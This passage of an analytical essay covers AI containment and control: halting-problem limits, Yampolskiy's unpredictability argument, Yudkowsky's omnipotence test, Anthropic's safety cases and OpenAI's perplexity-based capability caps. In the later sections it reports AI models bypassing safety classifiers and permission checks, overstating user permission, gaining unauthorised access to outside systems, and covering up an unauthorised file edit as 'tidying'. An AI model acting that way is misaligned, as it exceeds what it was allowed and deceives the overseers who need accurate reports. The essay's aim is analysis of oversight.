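The theorem rules out a checker that always finishes and is always right, but it allows one that approves only programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest. As long as its definition of harm was correct, such a checker would never approve a harmful program, though it would reject some harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues write that any practical method must have some error rate, however small, but those errors can all be rejections of harmless programs.

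Pérez-Acle examines what a gatekeeper can establish if it accepts only evidence that a machine can check in finite time. What it can establish depends on the rule.

| Rule | Can the gatekeeper confirm every violation? | Can it confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secret memos the program receives | No | No |
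| Eventually answer every customer | No | No |
| Any of these, within a fixed time limit | Yes | Yes, but sometimes only by spending nearly the whole limit |

A gatekeeper who sees the safe open has proof of a violation, but watching it stay closed for a thousand steps doesn't show whether it will open at the next. Leaks can be harder to confirm, because the gatekeeper can't tell a report that has stopped from one that is merely slow. Longer rulebooks help, but every rulebook that makes no mistakes leaves out some compliant program of about its own length.

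If the time limit is an hour, the gatekeeper can run a copy of the program in isolation for that long and see what happens. No shortcut works for every program. If a checker always needed only a minute, someone could write a program that ran the checker on its own code and then used the remaining 59 minutes to do the opposite of what the checker predicted.

Real computers also have limited memory, which makes the halting problem solvable for them in principle. A machine with M bits of memory has 2ᴹ possible states, so if it runs for more steps than that without new input, it must repeat a state and will loop forever. But 300 bits allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues add that checking a computer this way takes a much bigger computer, which would need an even bigger one to check it.

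Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs and found that the difficulty comes from programs designed to defeat a checker, not from typical ones. This is reassuring about accidents, but less so about an AI that wants to get a harmful program past its gatekeeper. The gatekeeper could refuse to run any program unless the AI supplies a proof that it is safe. Finding a proof may take forever, but checking one is mechanical and always ends. People would lose some useful programs this way, though how many is a practical question outside the theorem's scope.

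### Machines that can run any program

A month after the paper appeared, researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). They pointed out that engineers need to assess particular programs, not every possible program. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem can still be proved.

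This does not fully answer the paper, which assumes that a superintelligent machine could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. The theorem holds even for one fixed machine of this kind, because no general method could predict what it would do with every input. An ordinary computer comes close to being such a machine, and so does an AI agent that will run any code it finds.

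CSER responds to the assumption by arguing that developers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could in principle work through any program by hand, but people choose what to work on for reasons, and an intelligent machine presumably would too. Alfonseca and colleagues think the restrictions needed for formal proofs would make a machine useless against problems such as epidemics and poverty. They may be right about current methods of proof, but they do not show that such restrictions must always have this effect.

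Melo and colleagues propose building AI systems from parts already proved safe. In one of their designs, a separate "judge" program inspects each output and replaces any that it rejects with a harmless one. This works for any system that always halts, because the judge can inspect an output only after the system produces it. A language model that produces a limited amount of text always halts, but an agent that calls the model repeatedly may not, so they suggest adding a counter that forces it to halt after a fixed number of steps. They concede that the main difficulty is writing the judge, which requires specifying exactly which outputs people would accept.

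### Switching the machine off

Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. Leaving the machine switched off would prevent all harm but would not count as containment, because it would also prevent harmless actions. The theorem therefore has no bearing on whether a machine is unstoppable in the strict sense that no available action would stop it. Anyone could stop HaltHarm by unplugging the computer, even if nobody could tell whether it would have hurt anyone.

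The paper also assumes that the machine has at least one operation that harms humans. If people could remove every such operation, they would know the machine was harmless without having to predict its behavior. But for a system that talks to people or controls equipment, it may be very hard to know which operations are harmful.

### What the machine cannot predict

A superintelligence that runs on a computer cannot solve the halting problem either. It could not have a method for correctly predicting what every program will do, and the programs it might try to predict include rival AI systems and its own successors. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, cites a principle named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, which implies that an agent designing another agent must approve the design without knowing exactly what the new agent will do. An AI building a more intelligent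 version of itself would thus have a problem much like the one its makers had.

This limit rules out omniscience, as do the limits on physical prediction that Ball relies on. But these limits apply to humans too, so they leave open whether an AI could be omnipotent relative to humans. The AI might be much better than humans at judging particular programs. If it had a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, it would know that the search program will never open the safe, while human gatekeepers might not know this.

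### Yampolskiy's argument from unpredictability

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has argued for years that people cannot control a superintelligence. His concern is that people cannot control a system whose behavior they can neither explain nor predict. He does not rest his case on the halting problem. In a June 2026 interview on the podcast *Into the Impossible*, he called it "not important", since developers design their own program and can choose one that halts.

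Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, defines the control problem as the question of how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence. He imagines a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop. If the car takes the order literally, it stops in the middle of the highway. If it has some common sense, it pulls over onto the shoulder. If it tries to work out what the passenger wants, it drives to a rest stop, guessing that they need a toilet. A car with full authority takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order. Yampolskiy thinks that giving an AI more autonomy reduces human control and giving it less reduces safety, so no level of autonomy guarantees both.

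To show that even literal obedience must fail, he imagines ordering the machine to "Disobey!" If it obeys, it disobeys, and if it disobeys, it obeys. But this is much like asking an omnipotent being to make a shapeless cube, and failing to carry out a contradictory order does not mean the machine is out of control. The paradox shows that no machine can carry out every order, but it gives no reason to doubt that a machine could carry out all the orders that aren't contradictory.

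Yampolskiy's argument about prediction is more important. If a person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence, that person could make the same decisions and so would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. This makes it plausible that no unaided person could predict everything such a system does, but people might still predict a great deal, as Yampolskiy accepts. He writes that the developers of Deep Blue did not know which moves it would make, but knew that it would try to win.

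He also cites Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's theorem that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. He concludes that people cannot regulate a superintelligence because they cannot model one. But how much a regulator has to model depends on its purpose. For example, a fence can keep a horse in a field without modeling how the horse decides where to graze.

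### Control without prediction

Whether unpredictability prevents control depends partly on what control means. In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider defines complete control as full predictability together with total adherence to safety requirements. By this definition, people lack complete control of anything they cannot fully predict, including a car that a friend is driving. If control means the ability to limit, correct or shut down a system, the claim that an unpredictable system is uncontrollable needs further argument.

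Someone can predict a thing without being able to control it, and vice versa. Astronomers predict eclipses to the second, but nobody can prevent one. A bank may hire a trader whose decisions no manager understands and put only a million dollars in the trader's account. The managers cannot predict a single trade, but if the trader cannot borrow or reach other accounts, they know the bank will not lose more than a million. A guarantee holds whatever the other side does, so the managers do not need to know what the trader will do. Prediction matters when neither side can guarantee a result, as in Matching Pennies.

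People can also predict a result without predicting the steps that lead to it, as in Miles's comparison with an amateur playing a grandmaster. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, another online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, applies this to AI systems in the world. It says that as these systems grow more intelligent, they can be expected to become harder to predict in detail but more certain to reach their goals. That is good news only if the system is aligned, because the result people could predict when facing a hostile system is their own defeat.

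Most people want more from control than a limit on what a system can do. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes being able to dictate what other things do from being able to achieve what one wants. It gives the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but stays hungry because he or she cannot cook. The bank's limit caps its losses but does not make the trader earn anything. Yampolskiy's definition of the control problem includes benefiting from the AI, so he could accept that people might restrict a superintelligence this way and still say they had not solved the problem.

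### Unknown moves and rare errors

Yampolskiy's best reply is about how people would know that a limit works. In the 2026 interview he says that testers of ordinary software know which unusual cases to check, but would not know what to look for in a system that learns and improves itself. He compares them to a chess player who sees two or three moves ahead, playing a grandmaster who sees twelve. The weaker player cannot tell whether a strange move is brilliant or a blunder. Chess players at least know which moves are legal, whereas a superintelligence might find a way around the limit that nobody had thought of, and the people who set the limit would then have been wrong to think they had a guarantee. The bank's managers, for example, might not know that the trader can persuade a clerk to open another account.

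This is a serious objection, but its force varies with the subject. Yampolskiy's 2019 paper reports an argument that the rules of chemistry are understood well enough that even an arbitrarily intelligent agent should be unable to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. Human psychology, it adds, is full of surprises, so people should expect a superintelligence to find ways of influencing them that they could not foresee. A limit that depends on well-understood physics is therefore safer than one that depends on a guard's judgement. It is less clear whether people could restrict a system by physical means alone and still get much use out of it.

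Proofs might reduce the need for foresight, but Yampolskiy doubts that people could rely on them. He says no human could verify a proof a billion pages long. A program could, and in October 2026 the proof checker Lean verified OpenAI's much shorter refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Yampolskiy objects that someone would then have to verify the verifier, and so on without end. He adds that people have found errors in proofs that others had cited for years. A verifier can be short enough for many people to inspect, which makes such errors much less likely but not impossible. It also cannot show that the statement it verified is the one people needed.

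He thinks that even a tiny chance of error is too much. If one decision in a billion would kill everyone, a system making billions of decisions a minute would soon do so. At a billion decisions a minute, a 99% chance of surviving a century would require a fatal error rate of about one in five quintillion (5 × 10¹⁸). But this calculation treats every decision as a separate chance to destroy humanity. If the system's reach were limited, most decisions would carry no such risk, and safety would depend on how long the limits held.

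*Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps opposing arguments about AI risk, lists Yampolskiy's premises that permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a hundred years or more, and that people would get no second chance. He compares this to building a perpetual motion machine, which the conservation of energy rules out, but he has no comparable law against lasting safety. He has collected more than fifty impossibility results from various fields, and said in the interview that none of them is crucial to his argument. This means that the argument doesn't fail if one of them turns out to be wrong or irrelevant, but also that none of them proves his conclusion.

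Jan Leike, then a head of AI safety at OpenAI, answered the demand for certainty by saying that nothing in the real world is perfect, only "good enough" or not, according to *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, an opinion piece by the philosopher Tamlyn Hunt in Scientific American. Yampolskiy also sees some value in imperfect safety. He told Hunt that research might raise the chance of a controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%, and he writes in a passage reprinted in Berlinski (2023), *Is the AI control problem insoluble?*, that people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts.

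At a conference in Seoul in September 2026, Yampolskiy said that real control of a system requires predicting its specific actions as well as its general behaviour. Viet Nam News' *AI tools can bring benefits, but superintelligence poses different risks* (2026) reports that he also wants developers to prove their products meet safety guarantees under all circumstances, rather than leave others to prove them dangerous. The halting problem does not make this demand unreasonable, because developers would need a proof only for the system they chose to build. Yampolskiy expects nobody could produce one for a superintelligence, and says his position amounts in practice to a ban.

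## The omnipotence test for AI designs

Yampolskiy wants developers to prove that their AI systems are safe under all circumstances. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), in *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, asks them to suppose, while they are still designing an AI, that it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any possible outcome just by choosing it. If it would then do terrible harm, he says they should treat this as a bug and change the design, even if the AI is nowhere near having such power.

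Yudkowsky set out the test on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in mathematics and AI alignment. An AI passes if it would stay aligned, or at least cause no catastrophe, if it gained unlimited power. It also passes if it would fail safely, for example by pausing to ask its users what to do.

### Removing guesses about what an AI cannot do

The test is to imagine that an AI is literally omnipotent and omniscient, in order to expose safety arguments that depend on its limits. It is not a prediction that anyone will build such an AI. Suppose an AI would copy itself onto other computers if it could, and its developers aren't worried because it doesn't know how. When they imagine it knowing everything, they can see that only its ignorance was stopping it.

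Yudkowsky thinks developers cannot be very confident about how much power an advanced AI could gain or how fast it could act. If an AI would do no harm even with unlimited power, its developers would not need to know whether he or Ball is right about how quickly it could master molecular engineering.

He also asks why anyone would want a computer to spend time looking for ways to hurt people. In his view, an AI that searches for a way around its security measures already has a bug, even if its developers are sure the search will fail. An employer would probably also see a problem with a night guard who tried the handle of the safe every evening, even if the lock was good.

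The test applies a broader rule. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* states that an AI should be designed never to come into conflict with its operators. If an AI has an off switch, its developers should first ask how to make the AI want the switch to exist, and only then how to guard the switch. An AI is called corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down without resisting. Yudkowsky says this line of thought is part of the reason for studying corrigibility.

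### Rockets, pause buttons and approved plans

Yudkowsky compares the AI to a rocket. Suppose NASA found that an alignment of four planets would crash the rocket's software and make the engines explode. Even if no such alignment were expected for a hundred years, the engineers would take the problem seriously. They would conclude that the code handled some general case wrongly, and that other conditions might cause the same failure.

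Something similar happened in June 1996, when the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch. Its guidance software came from the Ariane 4. Engineers had left one calculation unprotected because they assumed a certain number could never get large enough to cause an error. That assumption about what the rocket could not do was true of the Ariane 4, but the more powerful Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed faster, so the number overflowed and the guidance system shut down.

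In another of Yudkowsky's examples, programmers watch an AI for unexpected gains in ability and pause it if they see one. This works only if the gains are slow enough for people to react. If the programmers check once an hour, an ability that doubles every five minutes grows 4,096-fold between checks. Yudkowsky would instead have the AI detect any new ability itself and pause until a programmer approves its use. He concedes that there may be no design that can use unlimited power safely, but thinks an AI should at least be able to notice that something strange has happened and suspend itself.

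The AI would then have to recognise a new ability when it got one. It could probably detect a sudden jump, but if it improved slightly every day, each day's improvement might be too small to trigger a pause. Its developers could have it compare itself with the last version they approved rather than with the previous day's version. They would still have to decide how much improvement counts as a new ability.

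Yudkowsky also recommends approving plans instead of listing forbidden ones. Suppose the makers of a household robot forbid it to use knives, light fires or leave the house. If it later learns to order chemicals online, nothing on the list stops it. If it may carry out only plans like those its owners have approved, it won't order chemicals until they approve that too. It is hard to decide which plans are alike. A robot with permission to tidy the kitchen might throw everything away, or it might ask about every cup. Yudkowsky wants the robot to generalise conservatively, so it would sometimes refuse harmless, useful plans, just as a checker that approves only programs it can prove safe will reject some safe ones.

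He does not object to physical barriers. Developers might design an AI that does not want to communicate with the outside world without approval, and still put its hardware in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. They should design the AI on the assumption that every barrier will fail, and build the barriers on the assumption that the design has failed and the AI does want to get out. Estimates of the AI's real abilities are useful when building the barriers, because these only have to hold an AI that obeys the laws of physics.

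### People who would fail the test

Few people would pass this test. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon describes a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible, and uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon thinks anyone else would abuse the ring too. Countries use elections and courts to limit what such people can do in office. If these limits are good enough for a government, someone might ask why an AI should need to be safe without them.

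One answer is that an AI, unlike an official, has designers. Yudkowsky asks why developers who would build a dangerous program and then hold it in check don't "write different code instead". But developers don't write the aims of a present-day language model line by line. They train it on enormous amounts of text and then reward the behaviour they want, and its tendencies emerge from that process. They might agree that the model has a bug without knowing what change to the training would remove it.

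A better answer is that limits on officials work because officials are alike in many ways. A minister cannot copy herself, and courts have had centuries to learn how ministers cheat. People have much less experience of what an AI might do, so they have more reason to want it to be safe without relying on limits. This supports the test as a goal, but it does not show that developers should reject every AI that fails it, particularly a weak one whose limits they understand well.

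An AI can also pass the test too easily. A pocket calculator would do no harm if it became omnipotent, and neither would a program that shut down whenever anything unexpected happened. Developers want an AI that passes and is useful, but the more varied its work, the harder it is to say in advance what it should do with a new power.

In the discussion below Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, a commenter named Paul asks whether an AI made of many parts should be safe even if one part became omniscient and the others did not. He calls this "pretty ambitious" and does not expect large differences in power to arise unnoticed by the AI systems that design new ones. He also thinks developers can say fairly precisely how large a difference would be safe. The reply is that the system should detect when one part gets too far ahead, and then limit that part or suspend itself.

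That may be hard to arrange. In Melo and colleagues' design, the program under inspection might become far more capable than its judge and produce harmful outputs that the judge approved without detecting the harm. Developers could add a cruder alarm, such as a limit on how much computing power the inspected program may use. But to set the limit, they would have to estimate how much more capable than its judge the program can safely be. Paul thinks people can make such estimates, but Yudkowsky does not want safety to depend on them.

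### Planning for a situation that will never arise

Heninger and Johnson think chaos limits prediction, and for that reason alone no AI will ever know everything. Developers who spent their time on the test might therefore neglect dangers that could actually occur.

Yudkowsky's rocket analogy is meant to answer this objection, and it succeeds when the extreme case reveals a fault that would also matter in ordinary ones. Some failures occur only at the extreme. A road bridge would collapse under a million lorries, but that doesn't mean the engineer made a mistake. To tell the two kinds of failure apart, developers can ask what an AI would do with slightly more power than it has now. If it would misuse access to one more computer, they have found a fault that matters today. If it would do harm only after rewriting the laws of physics, they can probably leave the problem for later.

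Developers also cannot run the test. They can put a model in a simulation that seems to give it great power and watch what it does, but the model may realise the situation is artificial. So they have to judge its aims from its behaviour with ordinary powers, and argue that those aims would stay the same if its powers grew.

### The incompetence gap

An AI that passed the test might still be unsafe with less than unlimited power. The test gives the AI perfect knowledge, which removes the dangers that come from ignorance. Suppose an AI controls the dams on a river and cares above all that nobody drowns. It would release the right amount of water at the right time if it knew everything, but it might flood a town if its forecast were slightly wrong.

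A system can become more reliable and more dangerous at the same time. Suppose it makes a serious mistake in one in 1,000 decisions, and each mistake harms ten people. A later version makes a mistake in only one in 10,000, but it has so much more responsibility that each mistake harms 10,000 people. The expected harm per decision has risen a hundredfold, from 0.01 people to one.

*Superintelligent AI will make mistakes*, a 2025 forum post, is about this danger. Its phrase "incompetence gap" describes the difference between what an AI has the power to attempt and what it can do without serious error. The author accepts that incompetence might occasionally save people, because an AI that wanted to kill everyone could bungle the attempt. But killing everyone would soon be well within a superintelligence's abilities, so the author thinks this protection would become almost worthless. The author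 fears that an AI able to kill everyone would do so by accident.

The author thinks AI systems will spread widely and do real work during the years when they are powerful but still make mistakes. A common story about superintelligence is therefore too simple, in the author's view. In that story, such accidents don't happen because an AI goes from clearly less intelligent than humans to effectively omnipotent while doing nothing except quietly improving itself.

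The author also doubts that people could recognise a superintelligence's errors. They would miss some, as Yampolskiy's comparison with a weak chess player suggests, but anyone can recognise a flooded town. It matters more whether people see the mistake in time and can undo the damage. They would have a much better chance of both if the AI tested its plans on one small river first.

Yudkowsky's test does not cover mistakes, but some of his designs would help people catch them. If an AI paused whenever it gained a new power, people could check how well it used that power before letting it continue. They might still approve it too soon, especially if the AI believed it was ready and told them so.

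An AI could cause a disaster in this way without being omnipotent relative to humans. It would only need to be able to do damage that people could not repair. If it often made serious mistakes, there might be few outcomes it could guarantee.

Safety reports can leave out this danger. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does not count honest mistakes or sloppy code as misalignment in its risk assessment. He repeats an example from Nate Soares, in which an AI is careless when it starts other AI agents or trains a new model. The new agents or model might be misaligned even if the original AI was not.

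### Arguments from inability

Developers often argue that a model is safe because it could not do much harm if it tried. This argument from inability may be correct, but the omnipotence test sets aside its main premise. Anthropic's reports on its own models show how much a real safety case can rely on that premise.

Anthropic (2025) began a pilot report with evidence about what Claude Opus 4 could do and what it tended to do. In February 2026, Anthropic again gave two reasons for thinking that a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, was unlikely to sabotage its work. The company did not believe that the model had dangerous coherent goals, or that the model could deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence. The second reason supports the first, because a model that was good at deception could hide dangerous goals.

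By September the case covered several kinds of risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes one model released with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic judged that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It also judged the model to be much less capable than Anthropic's own researchers and engineers. For misalignment, it relied on an argument from its August risk report, which uses evidence about both the model's aims and its limits.

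| What Anthropic concluded | What the conclusion rests on | What happens as ability grows |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot replace the experts needed for a new weapon | Inability | At some point it becomes false |
| The model cannot replace Anthropic's researchers | Inability | At some point it becomes false |
| The model is unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment | Aims, judged mostly from its behaviour | The aims may stay the same, but the evidence gets weaker |
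| People would probably detect and stop most serious misbehaviour | Inability to act in secret for long | It gets weaker |

Only the conclusion about hidden misalignment concerns the model's aims, and even that depends partly on the model's inability, because Anthropic's evidence assumes that the model is not good at reasoning, planning and acting in secret. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this assumption were false. Anthropic's evidence about the model's aims and its ability to catch misbehaviour could therefore fail together, so they are less independent than Yudkowsky's two lines of defence.

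The August report breaks down the risk from misalignment into factors. In simplified form,

expected harm = chance of misalignment × harm if it occurs × fraction of that harm that nobody prevents.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 1 in 100 chance of being misaligned, that a misaligned model could do 1% as much harm as a full catastrophe, and that people would prevent 90% of that harm. The expected harm is then 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1, or one hundred-thousandth of a catastrophe. The omnipotence test sets the last two factors to 1, which raises the expected harm a thousandfold, to one hundredth of a catastrophe, although the model's aims have not changed. To pass, a developer would have to make the chance of misalignment almost zero and have good evidence for it.

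Anthropic's monitoring also found behaviour that Yudkowsky would count as a bug. In rare cases, Mythos 5.1 got around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had allowed. In very rare cases, it started other agents with their permission checks turned off. These cases made up fewer than one in 10,000 of the monitored outputs, and Anthropic says the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own. That makes the behaviour less alarming, but a model that bypasses safeguards to finish a task could do great damage if it had more power and a badly chosen task.

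Arguments from inability are still useful to developers. Giving a model a hard task and seeing whether it fails is easier than finding out what it would do in situations that have never occurred. For a weak model, such an argument may be the best evidence anyone has. Its main disadvantage is that developers have to keep checking whether it still holds.

### When a model becomes more capable

In April 2026 Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but said it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* gives the company's explanation, which compares the model to an expert mountain guide who is more careful than a beginner but leads climbs in more dangerous places. If the chance of misalignment halves while the possible harm rises tenfold, the expected harm is five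 times as high.

Anthropic also found errors in how it had trained, monitored, evaluated and secured that model. It did not think the errors posed a significant risk at that level of ability, but said that more capable models would need more rigour. It rated the overall risk as very low, though higher than before. In July, Anthropic still rated the alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 as very low, partly because the model's observed ability to act covertly had not reduced the company's confidence. In September, it rated the risk of Mythos 5.1 as low.

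It changed the rating because of incidents during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic says that Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems on four occasions. It found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The fourth, from January 2026, was found later in transcripts that the search had missed. Mowshowitz notes that the company had not intended to give the models this access and did not notice until events at OpenAI led it to look back. Anyone who had argued that the models could do no harm outside the tests because they had no way out would have been wrong, even if the models had not become more capable.

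Growing ability can also make inability harder to measure. In August, Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased system called Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because the company's most concrete tests no longer captured increases in ability (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). If two models both get nearly every question right, the results cannot show how much better one is than the other. An argument from inability can therefore lose its evidence even if its conclusion is still true.

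Outside reviewers have questioned such arguments too. In February, Anthropic claimed that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed this claim. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concludes that Anthropic did not adequately support the claim, though it does not say the claim was false.

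Anthropic released a stronger model, Mythos 5.2, in November. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), explains which parts of the case had changed. The model was better at acting covertly, which weakened the claim that it could not hide much, and therefore the claims that severe hidden misalignment was unlikely to exist or to cause much harm. Anthropic thought its other evidence still supported its conclusions, and treated the rest of its argument as unchanged. Mowshowitz broadly agreed for this model, but worried about the method. If the company only asks what each new model adds, it may dismiss one small change after another and keep an argument that no longer works.

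The argument about AI research had less margin. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at twice the pace of progress it would have had without AI's help. Mowshowitz cites an estimate of 1.88 times, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and argues that Anthropic could not confidently say the pace was below two. Anthropic reported in its system card that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. The next day, it disclosed in a financial filing that it considered the threshold met because of what it expected from future models. The two statements are compatible because the threshold covers expected as well as observed acceleration, but they show that a finding that the threshold has not been crossed may hold only briefly.

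As a developer becomes less able to argue that its model is incapable of causing harm, it needs better evidence about the model's aims. Researchers can get some of this evidence by looking inside the model. In one test, an early version of Mythos Preview gave itself permission to edit a file it should not have had access to, then removed the evidence and described the removal as harmless tidying. The researchers found activity inside the model that they associated with concealment and strategic manipulation, so they did not have to rely on its explanation.

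This evidence does not depend on the model's honesty, but researchers must interpret the activity correctly. They may also find it harder to learn from the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling what it wrote there and at completing hidden side tasks without detection. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor. Unless developers find evidence about models' aims that stays reliable as models improve, they can keep their arguments from inability true only by limiting the models' capabilities.

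## OpenAI's proposal to cap how far AI may exceed people

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, proposed in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree to limit how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies should raise these limits as safety techniques improve and humans become more capable. Before going past each limit, a company should have to demonstrate that its safeguards are good enough.

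The limits would apply even to an AI with perfectly good aims. Altman and Brockman write that something vastly beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. Yampolskiy makes a similar argument from unpredictability, and both arguments face the same reply, that a bank can cap its losses without understanding its trader. But Altman and Brockman also seem to value control for its own sake, because they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. If a perfectly aligned system ran the world and people could not overrule it, they might get everything they wanted, but only as long as the system's aims matched theirs.

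"Relative to people" could mean relative to an unaided person, the best expert in each field, or a company of ten thousand engineers with computers. Altman and Brockman do not say which standard they mean, but write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. The choice of standard matters more because the limits are supposed to rise with human capabilities. If people are measured with their AI tools, each new model makes them more capable and so raises the limit for the next one.

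OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had earlier suggested a different kind of limit. As one option, developers would agree that the most advanced AI should improve only at a certain rate per year. This would have compared AI with earlier AI, so AI could eventually have reached any level, whereas a limit on the gap between AI and people would hold until somebody raised it.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, points out that the new proposal leaves open how the limits would be enforced and what governments would do. Each company would gain by exceeding a limit that its rivals observed. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its strongest models in September to work on safety and security. It says that it lost ground to its competitors as a result, and that it did not know whether other laboratories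 held themselves to similar standards.

### How perplexity works

Altman and Brockman think perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, is the best basis for the limits. They call perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had argued for it eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point it gives a probability to every token that might come next. Perplexity measures how much probability it gave to the tokens that did come next:

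perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N),

where N is the number of tokens in the text and p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that the model gave to them.

Suppose a model gives the three tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. The model did as well as if it had guessed among four equally likely tokens each time. A second model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Lower is better, and a model that was always certain and always right would score 1. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity, cross-entropy loss or simply loss, which is about 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

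OpenAI measures its models on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of their training data, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki describes which abilities appeared as the resulting figure fell, and the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* reports what he expects next.

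| Log-perplexity on OpenAI's code | What the models could do |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Hold a fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Reason usefully by writing out steps |
| About 0.76 | Answer long-standing open questions in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Unknown, though Pachocki expects new abilities |

If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1 between GPT-3.5 and the model that answered the mathematical questions. The difference compounds with every token. If both models divide text into tokens the same way, the later one would typically give a 100-token passage about ten billion times the probability that GPT-3.5 would.

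Pachocki argues for perplexity partly because it stays useful as models improve. Developers have to replace ordinary tests whenever models start getting nearly everything right, but they have tracked perplexity for years. They can also measure it before the later stages of training, so it might give them early warning about a model whose abilities nobody has tested yet.

The warning would be vague, though. Pachocki accepts that nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear at which level, and that OpenAI may not be testing for the next ones. Anyone setting a limit at 0.70 would be guessing what a model at that level could do. He treats this uncertainty as a reason to have limits. He thinks AI could produce a rapid series of advances in pretraining, the stage in which models learn to predict text, as soon as 2027, and that methods of monitoring AI probably won't improve as fast.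 OpenAI wants passing the first limit to depend on how well people can monitor a model.

### How well people predict text

Setting a limit relative to people requires placing people on the scale. In a study published in 1951, Claude Shannon had a person guess English text one letter at a time. From the number of guesses, he estimated that each letter carries about 0.6 to 1.3 bits of information, or a perplexity of roughly 1.5 to 2.5 per letter.

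Buck Shlegeris and colleagues compared people with language models in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022). In one experiment, people guessed the next token of a text from the web. The other measured perplexity. Nobody can write down a probability for each of 50,000 possible tokens, so the researchers showed people two tokens at a time and asked how likely each was to be the real one. In both experiments, people did worse than even small models, including the smallest version of GPT-3 that OpenAI then sold. People have little practice at this task, and tokens are an unnatural unit for them, so training might narrow the gap.

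AI overtook people on perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, while it was still worse than them at almost everything else. Perplexity can rank models, but how soon a model predicts text as well as people do has little to do with how soon it matches human scientists. There is also no reason for progress to stop at the level of the people who wrote the text, because predicting text can be harder than writing it. For example, someone can easily multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the primes. To predict the primes from the product alone, a reader would have to factorise it, which is much harder.

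Companies would therefore need other tests to decide where on the scale to set a limit relative to people. They might find, for example, that models with a loss of 0.72 match the best human researchers, and agree to stop there. That would work only if future models with the same loss had about the same abilities.

### Kaplan's figures

On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer of Anthropic, welcomed OpenAI's figures and published Anthropic's own in return, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He said he was eager to work on shared measures, but thought pretraining loss had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

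Kaplan compared loss with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that Anthropic uses internally. The index combines the results of many tests into one number. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of online notes, explains that the method places models and tests on a common scale of difficulty, so not every model has to take every test. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives these figures from Kaplan's charts:

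| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 0.902 | 149 |
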